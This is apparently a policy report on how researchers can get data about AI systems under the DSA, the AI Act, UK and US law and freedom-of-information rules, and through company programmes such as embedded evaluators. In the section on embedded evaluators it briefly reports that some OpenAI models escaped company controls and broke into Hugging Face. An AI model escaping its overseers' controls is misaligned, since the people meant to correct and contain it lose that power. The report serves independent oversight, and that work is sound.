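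There are reasonable arguments for and against including ChatGPT's ordinary chat along with its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking but not its private messaging, which suggests that a product can be partly covered. But ChatGPT's designation does not appear to separate its functions, and the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems". Ordinary chat could well be a related system, because the same model produces answers with and without search, and the product has to determine when to search. Vermeulen and Lemoine proposed treating ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023 and are sympathetic to a broad reading. The Commission and the Irish regulator have not settled the question, but an early application for chat records could force them to.

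Until they do, researchers would be wise to ask for data that clearly concerns search, such as how often ChatGPT searches before answering questions about an election, which sites it cites, and how often users open them. OpenAI must also publish an archive of the advertisements it shows, which anyone can inspect without applying. Apart from this archive, the public-data route will offer little.

If an AI feature is part of a service already on the list, the Commission does not need to designate it separately. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports the Commission's view that large AI models can fall under the DSA in this way, and quotes a Commission source contrasting ChatGPT with Grok, which is built into a social network. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, are covered because Google Search is. Quill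 would be covered inside the large search engine but not as a separate app, which has fewer users.

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems. Researchers could use Article 40 to find out how much of the fall in Grok's sexualised images came from new safeguards and how much from the subscription rule, which AI Forensics left open. X could answer this with daily counts of images for each type of user and a log of changes to the safeguards. Getting data on Grok's website and app, where AI Forensics found more explicit material, would be harder, because a researcher would have to persuade the regulator that both are part of X or a system related to it.

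### What has happened to applications so far

The vetted route opened much later than lawmakers intended. On 17 February 2024, the day it expected the new right to become usable, AlgorithmWatch submitted a request about chatbots and the European Parliament elections. But the Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules, which took effect 20 months later, long after the elections.

AlgorithmWatch applied again in the first week the system was working. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes a request for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read the AI Overview. If readers stop clicking, news sites lose the visits that pay for their reporting, which AlgorithmWatch treats as a systemic risk to media pluralism. Outsiders can count the Overviews in their own searches, but only Google knows what most of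 its users do after seeing one.

The organisation had also found several Overviews that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he left office. Overviews on political topics later became rarer in its tests. The organisation could not tell whether Google was responding to a complaint from AlgorithmWatch and others or had changed the product for another reason. Records of Google's changes could show what happened and when.

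Few others have applied. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media, and AI features were among the main subjects. In the Irish survey a year earlier, 103 researchers expected to make 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them in the first six months. The number received after almost seven months was about a ninth of those 448. Stating an intention in a survey takes little effort, and some researchers may be waiting for somebody else to succeed first.

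By May 2026, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), had received nine applications from four research institutions. Applicants had withdrawn six before a decision, and the regulator had forwarded the other three to the authorities responsible for the companies concerned.

The best-documented rejection is of a team from two Dutch universities. *If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes their attempt to obtain data from TikTok about paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The subject was a strong one because the Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. The team wanted public posts that TikTok's research tool did not supply reliably, and non-public data such as the content users had reported and the internal guidelines for moderators.

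The researchers applied on 28 October 2025, as soon as the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected their application on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven conditions: affiliation, commercial independence, data security, the need for the data and period requested, and the plan for publishing results. It met the other two, which cover disclosure of funding and the purpose of the study.

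Some of the objections were about paperwork. Both researchers work full-time at universities, but the documents they sent to prove it were not in English or Irish, the languages specified in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They had also applied before the regulator issued its guidance for applicants, which MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the day after their rejection. A second team could avoid those mistakes, but the other objections were about the substance of the application. The researchers had used the security and data plans that had worked in their grant applications, and these fell short of what the regulator wanted.

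Two accounts from September 2026 conflict on whether anyone has obtained vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to study AI Overviews. But according to Bruns's summary of the Weller talk, dated 16 September, no regulator had approved any request.

The official record supports Weller. In May the Commission described all 49 applications as still under assessment, which cannot be quite right, since Ireland had already rejected one. But *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying on 20 May that no researcher had yet obtained access. AlgorithmWatch says it sent a request to the German regulator but does not claim to have received data. Its request must therefore be one of the three that Germany forwarded or one of the six that applicants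 withdrew.

Vermeulen and Lemoine probably mistook AlgorithmWatch's application for an approval. AlgorithmWatch could in theory have won approval over the summer, but that would mean Weller, whose institute advises applicants, was wrong two weeks after their article appeared. Any later approval should be easy to confirm, because the regulator must publish a summary of each reasoned request.

Some countries are only starting to explain the system to researchers. Slovenia's regulator scheduled an introductory event for 2 December 2026 and plans to publish guidance in Slovene in 2027, according to Hunsky (2026, *AKOS*).

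### Strict vetting and small organisations

The data can be very private. A full record of what somebody watched or searched for may reveal an illness, a religion or an affair, and people often tell chatbots more than they would post online. A single leak from a research team would harm those users, and companies would cite it to oppose later requests.

A regulator must also be able to defend its decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi argue that an Article 40 application is a legal procedure whose result a company can challenge in court, and that applicants should prepare it much more carefully than a grant proposal. If an Irish court overturned the first approval because the regulator had overlooked a weak security plan, better applicants would suffer too. Goanta and Iamnitchi had their own application rejected, but they still say that as citizens they would be disappointed if such sensitive data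 were shared without strict safeguards.

The companies' version of this argument is less persuasive. They have told the Commission that researchers cannot be trusted with sensitive data, but as Weller pointed out, the same platforms regularly sell data to customers.

Careful preparation is expensive, however. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve their university's data protection officer, security staff, data managers and lawyers from the start, but a non-profit with six employees may have none of these specialists. Two universities that apply together may also need a contract that settles who is liable for a leak. Goanta and Iamnitchi's own team failed even though it included a legal scholar and two of its members had taken part in a trial of the procedure.

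In the Coimisiún na Meán survey, 58% of respondents named getting secure and stable funding as a barrier, more than any other problem. Respondents also worried about the application process (47%), meeting the compliance requirements (45%), and legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying large platforms (43%). 33% said their organisation lacked infrastructure or legal resources.

These figures probably understate the difficulty for small organisations, because 82% of respondents worked at universities and other academic institutions and only 12%, about 14 people, at non-governmental organisations. Even in this group, only 39% had access to a secure system for processing sensitive data, and 74% had legal support. The regulator found its respondents through research networks and personal contacts, so it cannot tell how common these problems are among all researchers. The survey also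 took place before anyone had applied, so it measured the difficulties people expected.

Funding is a particular problem because applicants have to disclose who is paying for the study before they can get the data. But 20% of respondents said their funding was still in progress or depended on getting the data. A foundation may not want to pay for a study that cannot start without a regulator's approval.

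Suppose a non-profit has a one-year grant of €133,000, the average in the European AI & Society Fund's accountability round, and one researcher spends two months preparing an application. This costs about €13,000 at Lighthouse's rate of €6,500 a month. If the company uses every stage of the procedure, the data takes nearly eight months to arrive, and keeping the researcher on for that time costs another €50,000. By then the non-profit has spent almost half the grant and has little more than two months left for the analysis. If the company does not object, about six months are left. The researcher can do other work while waiting, but a project grant may not pay for it.

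Applicants can avoid some costs without weakening the protection of users. A small organisation does not need to build a secure computer system if the regulator lets it use one run by the company or a third party. GESIS now advises applicants, and once a regulator approves a request, others will be able to see from the published summary what a successful one looks like. A non-profit can work with a university that already has the lawyers and security staff, although the non-profit's own people will see the data only if they qualify as applicants.

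Regulators can also match the safeguards to the sensitivity of the data. Coimisiún na Meán accepts that anonymous totals may carry less risk than personal records, and 45% of the researchers it surveyed expected to request totals or summary statistics. AlgorithmWatch needs little more than counts to answer its question about clicks. The delegated act allows methods of access other than sending files or opening a secure system, so a company's staff could also run the researchers' tests and return only totals, as city staff did in Amsterdam. Applicants would still have to prove their affiliation and independence, but not that they could protect millions of people's search histories.

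## What do other laws give researchers?

Outside the DSA, the main AI and online safety laws in the EU, Britain and the United States do not yet entitle researchers to a company's records of how people use its AI systems. The EU's AI Act and new state laws in California and New York require companies to publish some documents and report to officials. Britain has the power to give researchers access but has not used it, and an American bill to create similar access has not passed. Researchers are in a stronger position when a government uses the AI, because freedom-of-information laws let them request the government's records.

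### Posts and private conversations

Most proposals for researcher access grew out of concern about social media, and they define the data accordingly. A post has an author and an audience. The platform has a count of how many people saw it, and outsiders can often find it and save a copy. Researchers mainly want to know what spread, who saw it and whether the platform's recommendations helped spread it.

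Usually only the user sees a conversation with a chatbot, and the company's product writes half of it. A useful record would include the question, the answer, the date, the model version and whether the model searched the web. Removing names protects users less here, because someone who asks Quill, the hypothetical chatbot, about a rash may also mention their employer and two children.

The DSA can cover these records if a designated service holds them. The other legal route is data donation, in which people give researchers their own records. Data protection law in the EU and Britain entitles people to a copy of their own data, but it gives researchers no right to request that data themselves. Megan Wood, who works on a long-running study of children's health in Bradford, describes the practical difficulty in the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce's *Social Media Data Access to Reduce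 Online Harms* (2026). The study's researchers ask children how long they spend online, but the answers don't show what the children see there. Platforms could make it easy for children to donate their records, but Wood calls the present arrangements "opaque and discretionary".

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The enforcement system is still new. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, report that in October the Commission was consulting on its enforcement procedure and Italy was naming its national authorities.

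Most of the information goes to regulators. Every maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission on request, with some exceptions for openly released models. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. The public gets a summary of the content used to train each model. Researchers have no right to the evaluation results or the incident reports.

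The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and order the company to give them access, including to source code. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. An academic appointed as an expert could see parts of a system that vetted researchers under the DSA are unlikely to see. But the academic would be answering the Commission's questions under a duty of confidentiality, so this is closer to regulation than to civil-society scrutiny.

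The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers outside evaluators more. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, companies promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless the company cannot find qualified evaluators or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. A company can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. That limit would matter in disputes like the one Reuters reported over Anthropic's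 and OpenAI's control of what evaluators publish.

The company still chooses the evaluators and gives them the model but not its users' conversations. The chapter also concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A deliberate campaign to mislead voters might count as manipulation, but a chatbot that accidentally gives the wrong polling dates would not. The Commission receives full safety reports, while the public sees only summaries, and only as far as these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

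### Britain's unused power

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* amended the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content. Since 20 August 2025, ministers have been able to make regulations requiring online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. Until they do, the amendment does not require companies to give researchers any information.

The power is broad enough for a more open system than the DSA's. The law defines independent research as any research not carried out on behalf of a regulated company, so ministers could admit newsrooms and small non-profits as well as universities. It sets no minimum number of users for the services covered. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could run the system, or ministers could create a new body to do so. The regulations may provide for inspections, fines and criminal offences.

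They may also charge fees to both companies and applicants. Company fees could pay for the system's staff and secure computers, but high applicant fees would exclude the organisations that already struggle to pay for a DSA application.

Ministers must consult Ofcom, the data protection regulator, companies and researchers before acting, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first regulations. Ofcom set out three possible models in summer 2025. Almost a year later, the Taskforce complained that the government had published no plan for putting any of them into practice.

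Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded body, set up the Taskforce as an independent group of experts to advise on the problem. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the group's final recommendations from September. The Taskforce wants clearer guidance on web scraping (collecting public pages with software) and a standard way for people to donate their data. Its largest proposal is a statutory intermediary, an independent organisation that would approve researchers and give them secure access to data that only the companies hold.

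An intermediary could fix some of the DSA's problems. It could approve a researcher once and deal with several companies, so a team comparing Quill with a rival chatbot would not need to make two full applications. It could also keep supplying data for a study that runs for years. But Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, acknowledges that its governance, funding and technical design are still undecided, and proposes building it in stages. Guidance on scraping could be issued much sooner.

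The technology industry wants a narrower system. Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, published by a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, warns that researchers could identify people by combining supposedly anonymous data with other records. It also argues that applicants could make many requests that cost them little but cost companies a lot. It recommends starting with fixed sets of aggregated data and learning from the EU's mistakes.

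The privacy concern is reasonable, but totals would not be enough for a researcher who needs to read Quill's answers to judge whether they were dangerous. Companies could also leave out the most revealing totals if they alone chose which to release. The cost argument is weaker, because ministers can limit requests or charge for them.

### Would Britain's system cover chatbots?

It would cover only some of them, because the power applies only to services that the Online Safety Act regulates. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The Act would therefore cover Quill inside the search engine. It would also cover the separate Quill app if the app searched the web or let users share its answers with one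 another, but otherwise it probably would not.

The boundaries are uncertain even for well-known products. *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), by the law firm Winston Taylor, concludes that Replika, a companion app in which each user talks to a private character, would not count as a service for sharing content, but a site where users publish characters for others would. It suggests that ChatGPT's search function could be a search engine, but raises the questions of where search would end and chat begin, and whether a chatbot that gets its results from another company's search engine controls that engine enough to qualify.

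Whether a study qualifies also depends on its subject. The Online Safety Act concentrates on illegal content and harm to children, so a study of what chatbots tell teenagers about suicide should qualify. A study of accidental errors about polling dates might not, although it would fit the DSA's list of risks.

Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's sexualised images, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. On 8 December 2026, the UK government opened a consultation to help close such gaps (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The proposed rules would require providers of more chatbots to assess and reduce the risk of producing illegal content, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and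 the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

The announcement does not mention researchers. Ofcom may gain the power to investigate a private chatbot while researchers still have no way to request its data, unless the separate regulations on research cover the same services. The Taskforce has not provided this access either. Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce* lists social media, video, messaging, forums, livestreaming and "other regulated digital services" in its remit, but does not name chatbots.

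### The United States

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would give American researchers a right similar to the DSA's. According to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), researchers would send proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. If the foundation approved one, the social media company would have to make the study possible, subject to privacy rules. Companies would also have to publish an advertising library, figures on content moderation, real-time data on viral posts and descriptions of their ranking algorithms.

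The *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 1 December 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, as they have before.

According to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* would require applicants to belong to an American university or non-profit, and they could not request direct messages, biometric data or precise locations. The bill covers platforms where people see one another's content, so it might help somebody study Grok's public replies on X, but it probably wouldn't cover a standalone chatbot.

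California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both require the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of dozens of deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires them to publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

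Neither law gives outsiders a right of access. Suppose Quill's maker publishes a statement that its new model passed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons. A researcher can read the statement and compare it with the company's earlier promises, but cannot demand the test questions, the model's answers or users' conversations. California also exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist cannot get them from the state. The state will publish anonymised annual summaries of the reports, starting in 2027.

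Published promises still have some value, because an investigator or a former employee can show that a company broke them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### AI used by governments

Anyone can usually make a freedom-of-information request without proving that they are a researcher or explaining what they want to study. British authorities normally have 20 working days to answer. They can withhold some information, for instance to protect personal data, trade secrets or law enforcement, but the applicant can appeal to a regulator and then to the courts.

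The Spanish newsroom Civio won one such appeal. In 2018 it asked for the source code of BOSCO, software that decides whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had found that the software was rejecting some people who were entitled to the discount. The government refused, and two courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and security. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. The ruling should make similar refusals harder to defend in Spain, but few newsrooms could pursue a case for seven years.

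The Swedish Social Insurance Agency repeatedly refused to give Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet information about a model that selected benefit claimants for fraud investigations. It argued that disclosure would help people evade its checks. The reporters could analyse the model only because a separate government inspectorate had collected data on the model's results for an earlier study and released it to them. They found in 2024 that the model wrongly flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds more often than others. The same request might have succeeded elsewhere, since Amsterdam gave Lighthouse much more information about a similar system.

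Requesters also need to know that a system exists. Public registers of algorithms list systems, usually with each one's purpose, owner and main data sources. The Dutch national register, which opened in 2022, had more than 1,000 entries by 2025. In Britain, central government departments must publish records for their more important algorithms. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024. Entries seldom include error rates for different groups, but a journalist can use an entry to write a precise request for the internal test that measured them.

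The AI Act will add an EU-wide register in which public bodies will have to record their use of high-risk systems, such as software that assesses benefit claims. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to December 2027. Entries on policing and migration will go into a section that the public cannot see, although errors by these systems can lead to people being wrongly detained.

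Researchers can occasionally use freedom-of-information law to obtain private conversations with a chatbot. In March 2025 *New Scientist* reported that it had used the British law to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. The law covered these conversations because Kyle had used ChatGPT for official work, which made them government records. It would not cover a private citizen's conversation held by OpenAI. If a city used Quill to answer residents' questions about benefits, a journalist could ask the city for its records of the exchanges, though the city would have to remove personal details and might argue that only Quill's maker held the records.

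The table sets these laws beside the DSA as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Who can use it | Services covered | Kind of data | Who decides | Penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, public data | Independent researchers, including non-profits | 28 designated services at the end of August | Public posts and similar material | The company | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | In use; X fined €120m for this and other breaches |
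| DSA, non-public data | Vetted researchers | The same services | Internal records, potentially including private conversations | Digital Services Coordinator | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | 49 applications by May; probably no access by mid-September |
| AI Act and code of practice | Experts the Commission appoints; evaluators that companies choose under the code | General-purpose models, mainly the most capable | The model itself; no right to conversations | The Commission or the company | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
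| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Independent researchers, if regulations allow | Services under the Online Safety Act, including some chatbots | Not yet defined; could include private records | Ofcom or another body | Not yet set | None; no regulations |
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Researchers at US universities and non-profits | Large social media platforms | Platform data, excluding direct messages | National Science Foundation, with the Federal Trade Commission | None, as it is not law | None; in committee |
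| California SB 53 | Anyone can read what companies publish | Developers of the most advanced models | Safety frameworks and summaries of tests | No application process | Up to $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Anyone can read what companies publish | Developers of the most advanced models | Safety frameworks | No application process | Up to $1m, then $3m | Takes effect in January 2027 |
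| Freedom-of-information laws | Usually anyone | Public bodies | Code, contracts, tests and officials' records | The public body, then a regulator or court | Usually an order to release the records | Long established; results vary widely |

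## What access do AI companies grant voluntarily, and on what conditions?

AI companies offer outsiders free use of their models, versions with fewer restrictions, published summaries of how people use their products and, since autumn 2026, places inside their offices. Researchers can usually publish what they learn from a public product without asking permission, but the companies want more say over publication when the access is deeper. None of their main programmes gives outside researchers the user conversations needed to measure how often a chatbot harms people.

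### What each kind of access can show

Free accounts and credits (prepaid use of a company's API) make outside testing cheaper. A team could use them to learn that Quill, a hypothetical chatbot, gets 30 of 200 election questions wrong, but not to learn how many voters ask it such questions.

Testers can learn how much depends on a model's safeguards by using a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes letting specialists in cybersecurity and biology test models with and without safety measures. Some outside groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If an unrestricted Quill writes convincing fake notices from an election office and the public version refuses, the team knows that only the safeguards prevent this and can study how easily users bypass them.

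Summary data on real use helps researchers estimate the scale of a problem. If Quill's maker reported that 0.4% of its two million daily conversations were about voting, that would be 8,000 a day. At the 15% error rate from the test, about 1,200 of them would contain a wrong answer, provided voters' questions resembled the test questions. Researchers would need access to the conversations themselves to confirm that they did.

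Evaluators inside the company can find out whether its monitoring had picked up the errors and whether anyone had warned managers. Some reviewers get more limited access. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Reviewers in that position can ask only about things they have some reason to suspect, while someone working inside the company with access to its systems may also come across problems they didn't suspect.

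### Programmes for researchers

Much of the free access is meant to help academics use AI in their own research, not study AI itself. *OpenAI Will Provide Free AI Models To Select Researchers* (Campbell, 2026) reported that ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, would start with 10,000 participants. A chemist, for example, might use a free account to write code. A researcher could also use one to study ChatGPT by prompting it, but a paid subscription would work just as well.

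The table compares this programme with others from the four companies. Apart from the first row, it describes them as they stood in 2025.

| Programme | Mainly for | Who can get it | Value | Data on other people's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (OpenAI) | Using AI | Selected academics | Free use of models | None |
| Researcher Access Program (OpenAI) | Studying AI | Researchers working on safety or social effects | Up to $1,000 in credits | None |
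| External Researcher Access Program (Anthropic) | Studying AI | Researchers working on AI safety | Free credits | None |
| AI for Science (Anthropic) | Using AI | Scientists, mainly in biology | Up to $20,000 in credits over six months | None |
| Gemini Academic Program (Google) | Both | Academics | Free credits | None |
| Llama models (Meta) | Both | Anyone who accepts the licence | Free download | None |
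| Meta Content Library | Studying social media | Academic and non-profit researchers | Access to a research tool | Public posts, but not chats with Meta's AI |

Credits cover the cheapest part of an investigation. At Sonnet 5.5's price of $10 per million tokens, the 62,400 answers from a year of weekly election tests on Quill would cost about $310 if each took 500 tokens. A $1,000 credit would cover about three years of answers, but not the cost of having people check them, which is hundreds of times higher.

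Researchers who use credits on public models generally do not need the company's approval to publish, but they must follow its ordinary terms of use. In 2025, OpenAI's terms forbade users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's forbade this without permission. Under similar rules, a team that tested whether teenagers could get around Quill's age limits might lose its account.

Meta cannot switch off a Llama model that a university has already downloaded, or see what researchers ask it. This makes downloadable models good for long experiments. But the downloaded copy lacks the instructions, search tools and filters that Meta adds to its own chatbot, so the two may answer the same question differently.

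Contracts for testing unreleased models are much stricter. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements in November 2025. One requires assessors to get OpenAI's written approval for each academic publication that uses their work. Another exempts findings about versions already available to the public. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidentiality can justify cutting material, but a company that must approve the facts can delay a finding it disputes.

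### What companies publish about their users

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published large studies of real conversations. Anthropic's Economic Index began in February 2025 with about a million conversations, which the company's Clio system sorted by type of work. About 37% were for software and mathematical tasks. Anthropic lets anyone download the totals, so economists can do their own calculations.

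In September 2025 OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of more than a million conversations. AI models classified the messages so that no person had to read them. By June 2025 about 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. The paper includes the models' instructions and compares their classifications with human judgements on a public collection of chats.

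An outsider can test those instructions on other conversations, but cannot draw a second sample from ChatGPT's records. The study left out users who said they were under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, and deleted conversations. These exclusions are sensible ways to protect privacy, but people may well delete the conversations that embarrass or frighten them. Anthropic also protects privacy by leaving out groups of conversations below a minimum size, which could hide a rare but serious harm.

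Rare harms are also the hardest to count. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, about 800,000 of those 1.2 million would be false alarms. The method may also have missed many people in danger. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations were hard to detect and measure. Nobody outside the company can check the estimate, though OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an uncomfortable number.

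Companies can make honest mistakes in the data they share. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to outside researchers left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the dataset did not match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. Outsiders have no second set of records for checking data from OpenAI or Anthropic.

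The companies also choose which questions to study. How often people ask Claude for help with code doesn't show whether the code works, and neither study measured how often a chatbot gave voters a wrong date. Some newer work looks at what happens to users. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, for example, describes OpenAI's plans for long-term studies of how AI affects students' learning.

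### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside groups often tested a finished model shortly before its release. In 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped the company's controls and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models for a living, so it would gain from deeper access, but it is right that testing only the version a company later releases cannot reveal a failure in the company's internal use of a model.

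In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published its conditions in an open letter. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum asked for the same access as a company's own assessors, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation and a direct line to the board. It also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

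OpenAI's next announcement, on 22 September, was vaguer than Altman's promise. It named no partner and set no terms of access, saying only that evaluators might work in OpenAI's offices for the most sensitive assessments (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). A separate document said that companies should have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

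Private talks over those terms were already under way. Reuters reported that both companies were seeking strict control up to at least 5 October. Ideas for protecting trade secrets included having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Stan reported that, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

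Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and tools similar to those Anthropic's risk assessors use. Anthropic gave up any veto but kept the right to remove information in categories agreed beforehand. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls within those categories. Anthropic's examples include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

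METR's terms used to be different. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it, though Anthropic did neither.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by its own team, starting in early December. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

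| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to internal risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Company's control over publication | No veto; can require cuts in agreed categories | Can request cuts, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request cuts; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
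| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether they think cuts were justified | How cuts affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected their conclusions |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

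Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumors. But if an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and the only written record is on Slack, OpenAI could keep the warning out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had refused and how the refusal limited its conclusions.

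Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has broken the September promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

What these assessments cover matters as much to people who study deployed AI as the terms do. OpenAI's first round focuses on models during training and internal use. Transluce is allowed to publish only about released models, but it will examine how well OpenAI tests for deception and manipulation, not what happens in ChatGPT users' conversations. An evaluator with the same kind of access could count the wrong polling dates in Quill's logs, but none of these assessors has announced such a study.

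### How much secrecy is justified?

Anthropic says it does not publish all its evidence because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both are real concerns. A full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards, for example, would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

The companies also have reason to worry about evaluators' security. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) had already described six levels of confidentiality, in which only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model and they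 discuss it by code name. Evaluators can reduce the risk further by working on the company's own laptops. These risks don't justify hiding a conclusion, since an evaluator can report a weak safeguard without explaining how to exploit it.

Privacy need not stop evaluators from counting harmful conversations, since a company can release only totals, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with when they are also evidence of risk. The first major test came on 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said it had been free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to keep out information that could speed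 up other developers.

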